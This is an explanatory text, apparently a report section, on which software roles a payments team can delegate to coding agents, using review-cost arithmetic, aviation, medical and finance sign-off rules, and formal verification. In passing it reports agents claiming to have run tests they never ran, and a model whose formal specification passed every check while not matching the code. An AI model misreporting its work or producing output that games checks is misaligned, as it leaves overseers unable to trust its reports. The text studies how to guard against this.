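An investigator could also attribute an agent's mistake to an engineer if the agent ran commands under her account, because the log may show only her name. Anthropic's first responder has its own account, which makes its actions easier to identify. The payments team could give its on-call agent a separate account before allowing it to change anything. An engineer investigating a double charge could then see immediately whether a colleague or the agent last changed the retry limit.

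## Which roles and critical paths need an accountable party

The payments team can see what its on-call agent did from the agent's separate account, but it still has to decide which jobs to give to agents. That decision may differ between parts of the same system. An internal sales report needs little accountability, but the retry code is on a critical path, which is a part of a system or its release process where a mistake is harmful and hard to undo.

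### Questions to ask before delegating

Five questions help to sort the tasks:

1. Can someone check the result without trusting the agent?
2. Can the team undo it?
3. How far would a failure spread before someone stopped it?
4. Does the work depend on lessons from earlier failures?
5. Will someone have to justify the work to outsiders?

An easy, independent check makes many of an agent's weaknesses irrelevant. Agents sometimes claim to have run tests they never ran, but that hardly matters if the harness runs the tests itself. Some results are much easier to check than to produce. A short program can confirm that a list of a million payments is in date order, however the agent sorted it. But nobody can quickly confirm that a new design for the payment service will still be easy to maintain in five years.

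Undoing a failure means repairing the damage as well as restoring the old code. The team can restore the previous retry code in minutes and refund the duplicate charges within days, but a customer whose rent payment bounced in the meantime still has a problem. If the failure published customers' addresses, the team cannot undo it at all.

How far a failure spreads depends partly on whether the team releases new code to every customer at once or to only one in a hundred. It also depends on what else uses the code. A two-line edit to a library shared by forty services may need more scrutiny than a new screen with two thousand lines.

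The question about past failures is harder to answer because nobody can list in advance everything an experienced colleague would remember. A rough test is to imagine giving the ticket and the team's written notes to a capable engineer in her first week. If the team would want someone who remembers the double charge to review her work, it should want the same review for an agent given the same notes.

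A good answer to one question can often make up for a bad answer to another. Deleting old customer records is irreversible, but an agent might safely do it if a separate program first confirms that each record has passed its retention date and the agent cannot access any others. However, if work has to be justified to outsiders, somebody still has to justify it, even when good tests make that easier.

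### When accountability can move with the work

Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, ask whether a company that hands a task to an outside AI service can also hand over accountability for it. Their answer depends on two things. Verification cost is what it takes to determine whether an output is correct, complete, defensible and usable. Responsibility transferability is how far contracts, professional rules or working practice let the duty to stand behind the output pass to someone else.

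Accountability can be delegated along with execution only if the work is easy to verify and responsibility for it is transferable. Extracting figures from standard invoices can meet both conditions, since the customer can compare a sample with the originals and the supplier can guarantee the accuracy of the figures. An audit opinion meets neither. Verification alone is not enough, since a lawyer who has checked every citation in a court brief remains responsible for it, whoever or whatever drafted it.

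If either condition fails, the company has to keep control of the evidence, review and sign-off, though an outside agent can still do much of the work. Companies can also split a job. An audit firm might let any agent extract and compare documents but keep the audit conclusion inside its own system.

Hydari and Muzaffar's theory is about boundaries between companies, and they illustrate it with cases but do not test it. When it is applied to coding agents, the second condition fails for almost every task, including the sales report, because the providers' standard terms make the customer responsible for output. The payments company can therefore delegate a great deal of execution but very little accountability. The effort of remaining accountable depends on how long the output takes to check. The sales report needs only a glance, while the retry code may take an engineer an hour.

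Under the theory, certification, warranties and insurance can make responsibility easier to transfer even when checking remains expensive. Hydari and Muzaffar expect execution to move to outside services first and responsibility later, and they give automated investment advice as an example. Algorithms took over the advising within the existing American rules for registered investment advisers, and regulators then clarified what those firms had to disclose and how they should oversee the algorithms. Hydari and Muzaffar also expect that after a serious failure, companies will bring evidence and sign-off back in-house before they stop using the outside tools.

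They also warn of "rule debt", which builds up when a company's decision rules move into informal instructions for agents. Suppose someone tells the on-call agent to raise the retry limit whenever more than 3 per cent of payments fail. That instruction is now company policy about customers' money, but it may have no owner, version history or test. The company will eventually have to find all these instructions and reconcile them with its official policy. This makes it risky to delegate a role that consists mainly of applying rules, such as approving releases, unless someone owns the rules.

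### What a review is worth

A simple calculation shows why the same review can be wasteful for one change and cheap for another. The figures are invented. Suppose 2 per cent of an agent's changes contain a fault and automated tests catch 90 per cent of the faults. The share of changes that reach customers with a fault is then

0.02 × (1 − 0.90) = 0.002

or one in 500. Suppose also that a human review costs $100 and catches half of the remaining faults.

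| | Sales report | Retry code |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one failure | $500 | $2,000,000 |
| Expected loss per change with tests alone | $1 | $4,000 |
| Expected loss that a review prevents | $0.50 | $2,000 |
| Cost of the review | $100 | $100 |

The review pays for itself only on the retry code. It breaks even when a failure costs $100 ÷ (0.002 × 0.5), or $100,000.

Limiting the spread of a failure can achieve more than a review. If the team first releases the retry code to 1 per cent of customers, a failure at that stage might cost $20,000, and the expected loss would fall from $4,000 to $40. The review would then no longer be worth $100. This assumes that the fault shows up during the trial, but a double charge that happens only when the bank's confirmations arrive late might not appear for weeks.

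The calculation also assumes that the tests catch 90 per cent of faults no matter who writes the tests. If one agent writes both the code and the tests, it may misread the ticket the same way in both, and the faulty code will then pass. If the tests catch only half the faults, one change in a hundred reaches customers with a fault, the expected loss on the retry code rises to $20,000 per change, and a review pays for itself once a failure would cost more than $20,000. A reviewer who relies on the tests may miss the same faults.

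Errors can also repeat across changes. If a model writes code on the wrong assumption that the bank always sends a confirmation, it could put the same fault into the retry, refund and subscription code in one week. The average loss per change would be the same, but the losses would come together, and a company that can survive one $2 million failure may not survive three.

The table also doesn't show who bears the loss. Suppose the double charges do $2 million of harm, mostly in customers' bank fees and missed bills, and the shop pays only $50,000. The shop's expected loss is then $100 per change. A review would reduce that loss by $50 but cost the shop $100, so a manager who counted only the shop's money would skip it, even though it would prevent $2,000 of expected harm. Whoever decides which changes need review should therefore count the customers' losses too.

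### Role by role

The table below applies the five questions to nine roles. Each role is named for its function, and one person on a small team may fill several.

| Role | Property it needs most | What can substitute for the agent's own accountability | What to delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch author | A result that others can check | Independent tests, small changes, and a person who submits the patch and answers for it | Most of the work |
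| Test writer | Independence from the code's author | Requirements that a person wrote first, and planted faults that the tests must catch | Most of the work, in a separate session |
| Reviewer | Independent judgement and the power to refuse | Automated checks or proofs of specific properties | Review of cheap, reversible changes |
| Release approver | Authority to stop, and knowledge of who would be harmed | A staged release that reverses itself when errors rise | Releases that the team can fully undo |
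| Database operator | Reversibility | Restricted permissions, a rehearsal on a copy, and backups that someone has tried restoring | Reading data and making rehearsed changes |
| First responder | Speed and a true account | A separate log, a short list of permitted repairs, and an engineer to call | Diagnosis and reversible repairs |
| Incident lead | Authority over priorities, and an explanation for outsiders | Very little | The timeline and draft updates |
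| Architect | Memory of past failures, and judgement about distant results | Decision records and working prototypes, but only in part | Exploring options |
| Safety signatory | A responsibility that outsiders recognise | Nothing, where a rule requires a named person | Assembling the evidence |

Test writing is riskier to delegate than it looks. A test never touches a customer's money, but the work in most of the other rows relies on tests, so a weak one does damage well beyond its own file. To guard against this, the team can have a person write down what must never happen, before any agent starts, and then try the tests on broken code. If an engineer deletes the line that prevents a second charge and every test still passes, the tests aren't checking for double charges.

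Approving a release can be nearly mechanical or need a great deal of judgement, depending on what is in the release. For a new font, an agent can watch the error rate and restore the old version if errors increase. The same procedure would be reckless for a change that deletes data, because restoring the old program would not bring the data back. A team that delegates release approval therefore needs a rule for recognising dangerous releases, and a person should own that rule.

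The incident lead is hard to replace for a different reason: she may have to make a choice that no test can show to be right, and explain it afterwards. When customers start paying twice, for example, she may have to choose between stopping all payments for an hour, which loses sales, and letting some customers pay twice while engineers look for the fault. The next day the shop's managers, its bank and its customers will want to know why she chose as she did, and whether she had the authority to. An agent could still help her by keeping the timeline, which people do badly while they are busy.

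Architecture does poorly on nearly every question. A design takes years to show its results and is expensive to reverse, and the reasons for rejecting an option often come from an old failure that nobody described well. Agents do make it easier to compare designs. Instead of comparing three designs only on paper, an architect can have an agent build a rough version of each and measure how they behave when the bank is slow, which gives her better evidence for the decision she still has to make.

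### Rules on signatures and independence

Aviation, medicine and finance had rules about who must sign and who must check long before coding agents existed. These rules tend to require a named person to take responsibility for the decision and, separately, a check by someone who did not do the work. Software teams often merge these two requirements.

For aircraft software, regulators accept the standard DO-178C, which sets stricter requirements when the consequences of failure are worse. Software whose failure could be catastrophic has to meet 71 objectives, 30 of them with independence, compared with 26 and two for software whose failure would have only minor effects. Independence means that someone other than the developer does the verification, but the standard also lets a tool do it. If nobody checks the tool's output, there has to be separate evidence that the tool works. That evidence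 would be hard to produce for a language model, because it can respond differently to the same input.

American rules on aircraft repairs require the person who approves the work to sign for it and add a certificate number. The signature covers only the work performed. Airlines must also have procedures that prevent people from doing required inspections of their own repairs.

The European Union's 2017 regulation on medical devices generally requires a manufacturer to have a qualified person responsible for compliance. That person's duties include ensuring that the company checks devices properly before releasing them, and the company may not put that person at a disadvantage for doing the job properly. This protection would be useful in any software team, because an engineer can't really refuse a release if she fears that delaying it will put her job at risk.

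Hydari and Muzaffar's question is close to one in American law about software that advises clinicians. Some of this software is exempt from regulation as a medical device, on conditions that include letting the clinician independently review the basis for each recommendation. If the clinician would have to rely mainly on the recommendation itself, the regulator may need to scrutinize the software.

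Hydari and Muzaffar cite the American audit standards, under which a conclusion without supporting documentation is worthless. An experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit must be able to see from the file who did the work, who reviewed it and when. At American brokerages, the people mainly responsible for designing or significantly modifying a trading algorithm must register with the industry's regulator. Brokers that give customers access to an exchange must, with narrow exceptions, stay in charge of the risk controls themselves, and the chief executive must certify those controls every year. The law gives this responsibility low transferability, since the broker cannot transfer it by contract.

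Under PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard, a company that manually reviews its code before release must use a reviewer other than the author, and management must approve the change. The standard does not specify whether the engineer who gave an agent its task may review the agent's code, so a payments team would be safer using someone else.

These requirements apply mainly to verification, release and certification, where Hydari and Muzaffar also expect companies to keep control. None of them by itself prevents an agent from writing a first draft.

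### Proof instead of trust

Formal verification is the most ambitious way to check an agent's work. Someone states a property of a program in mathematical language and proves that it holds for every possible input. A separate program, the proof checker, verifies each step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. He points out that a model's tendency to make things up does no harm here, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. People can therefore rely on the result without trusting the agent.

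The traditional obstacle to formal verification was the labor it required. The seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, has only about 8,700 lines of code, but proving it correct took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with the company Theorem that greatly reduced this labor for one kind of property. They began with fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Anthropic turned the expected outcomes of 239 such tests, from 123 open-source libraries, into statements that the compiled program exits normally for any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The work took a few weeks, with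 Claude writing the proofs and a proof checker called Rocq verifying them.

A fuzz test can find an input that causes a crash, but it can't show that no such input exists. The proofs do show this, within their limits. The Russian site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude also found and fixed hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed. One, in the widely used library libexpat, was a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. A typical proof ran to about 600,000 lines, which is too long for anyone to read, but no one needs to read it as long as the checker works and the statement being proved is the right one.

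The proofs' limits matter for the payments team. Anthropic modelled each program as running alone in a single thread, with a fixed amount of memory, on one type of processor. OpenNET notes that this leaves out problems with multithreading, code loaded at runtime, and faulty hardware. The proofs also don't rule out other kinds of bug. The retry code could satisfy a no-crash proof and still charge a customer twice. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such faults logic bugs, in which the software breaks an unstated rule about how it should work but rarely triggers the failures that automated tools look for.

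The team could instead try to prove that no order leads to more than one successful payment. It would need a mathematical model of the bank as well as of its own code. If the model assumed that every successful payment produced a confirmation, the proof might succeed even though real customers were paying twice.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) explains that a checker cannot detect a mistake like this, because it establishes only that a statement follows from a model, not that the model matches the program or that the statement matches what people want. The paper cites a benchmark in which researchers asked Claude to write a formal model of the etcd database's method for keeping its copies in agreement. Claude essentially reproduced a model from the appendix of a well-known paper. The result passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. Across leading AI models,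 the formal descriptions scored near 100 per cent on syntax and about 46 per cent on agreement with the code.

An error in the statement can be just as hard to notice. In another example from Tolmach and Klaus, researchers gave a model the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model translated the claim into formal language but specified that x was a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false claim became provable. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they benefit if customers think they need experts, but these examples come from other researchers' benchmarks.

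Proven code therefore still needs an accountable party, but the proof can make that party's job much smaller. An engineer who answers for the retry code would have to understand a page of assumptions and requirements instead of a thousand lines of code. She would have a good chance of noticing a false assumption about the bank, especially if she remembered the last incident.

The job is easiest where a good specification already exists. OpenNET reports that the Anthropic project also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression method follows its published standard. The team had less of a specification to work from for a subset of the Python language, so it ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both its own verified interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed 99.95 per cent of the time, and the differences were known edge cases.

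Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to name the properties that were proved instead of calling software "formally verified". He thinks proof suits a database engine far better than a user interface, which has no mathematical definition of correctness. Recent announcements about the messaging app Signal show why the wording matters. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's agents verified the app's core cryptographic protections down to machine instructions. *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that the proof covered a small test program for one-to-one messaging, not Signal's whole library. Both descriptions are accurate, but someone who read only the first might expect group chats to be covered.

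Proofs about compiled programs reduce what people have to take on trust, because they don't assume that the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, is free of bugs. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes extending this approach to x86, a type of processor much more common in ordinary deployments. That project combined leading models with guidance from human experts, so it is uncertain how much expert work it would take to verify an ordinary company's software.

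### The case for delegating more

Requiring an accountable person everywhere also costs money, and not only in salaries. Suppose engineers introduce faults in 3 per cent of changes to the retry code and agents in 1 per cent. With the same tests and the same $2 million failure, the expected loss per change is $6,000 for engineers and $2,000 for agents. Customers would probably prefer fewer double charges to an author who can explain them. They can have both fewer double charges and an accountable person if an engineer answers for code that an agent wrote.

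In *Own the Outer Loop*, Osmani (2026) bases his case for wide delegation on this division of work. Agents investigate, write and test, while engineers set the constraints, inspect samples, keep the evidence and decide what reaches users. Before a change ships, someone must be able to explain why it should exist, why it is safe enough and what they will do if it is wrong. That person can give a forum most of what it needs, even without having read every line.

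Experience with simpler automation also supports delegating more. Farrag and Saber cite a study in which open-source projects accepted 65 per cent of the security updates proposed by the bot Dependabot. Another study they cite found that 26 per cent of 351 popular projects used bots, with no consistent change in project performance after adoption. Kamalı and colleagues describe how teams in the 2010s automated build checks and much of the search for common bugs but left design decisions to people. These tools followed narrower rules than a coding agent does, so their record is encouraging but not decisive.

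The weak point in Osmani's arrangement is that the engineers may not understand the code well enough to answer for it. He acknowledges this, citing a randomised trial by Anthropic in which engineers who used AI scored 50 per cent on a quiz about their code, against 67 per cent for those who wrote it without AI. Without that understanding, an engineer who owns the decision is again approving code she can't explain.

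Sampling can help a team decide how much to delegate. The payments team might let agents merge low-risk changes and have an engineer closely read a random selection. If she reads 100 and finds no faults, the true fault rate is probably below about 3 per cent, which may be good enough for sales reports. The team would want much stronger evidence for the retry code. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one change in 500 has a fault, she would have to read about 1,500 without finding any. At thirty changes a week, that would take nearly a year, and the provider would probably have replaced the model before she finished.
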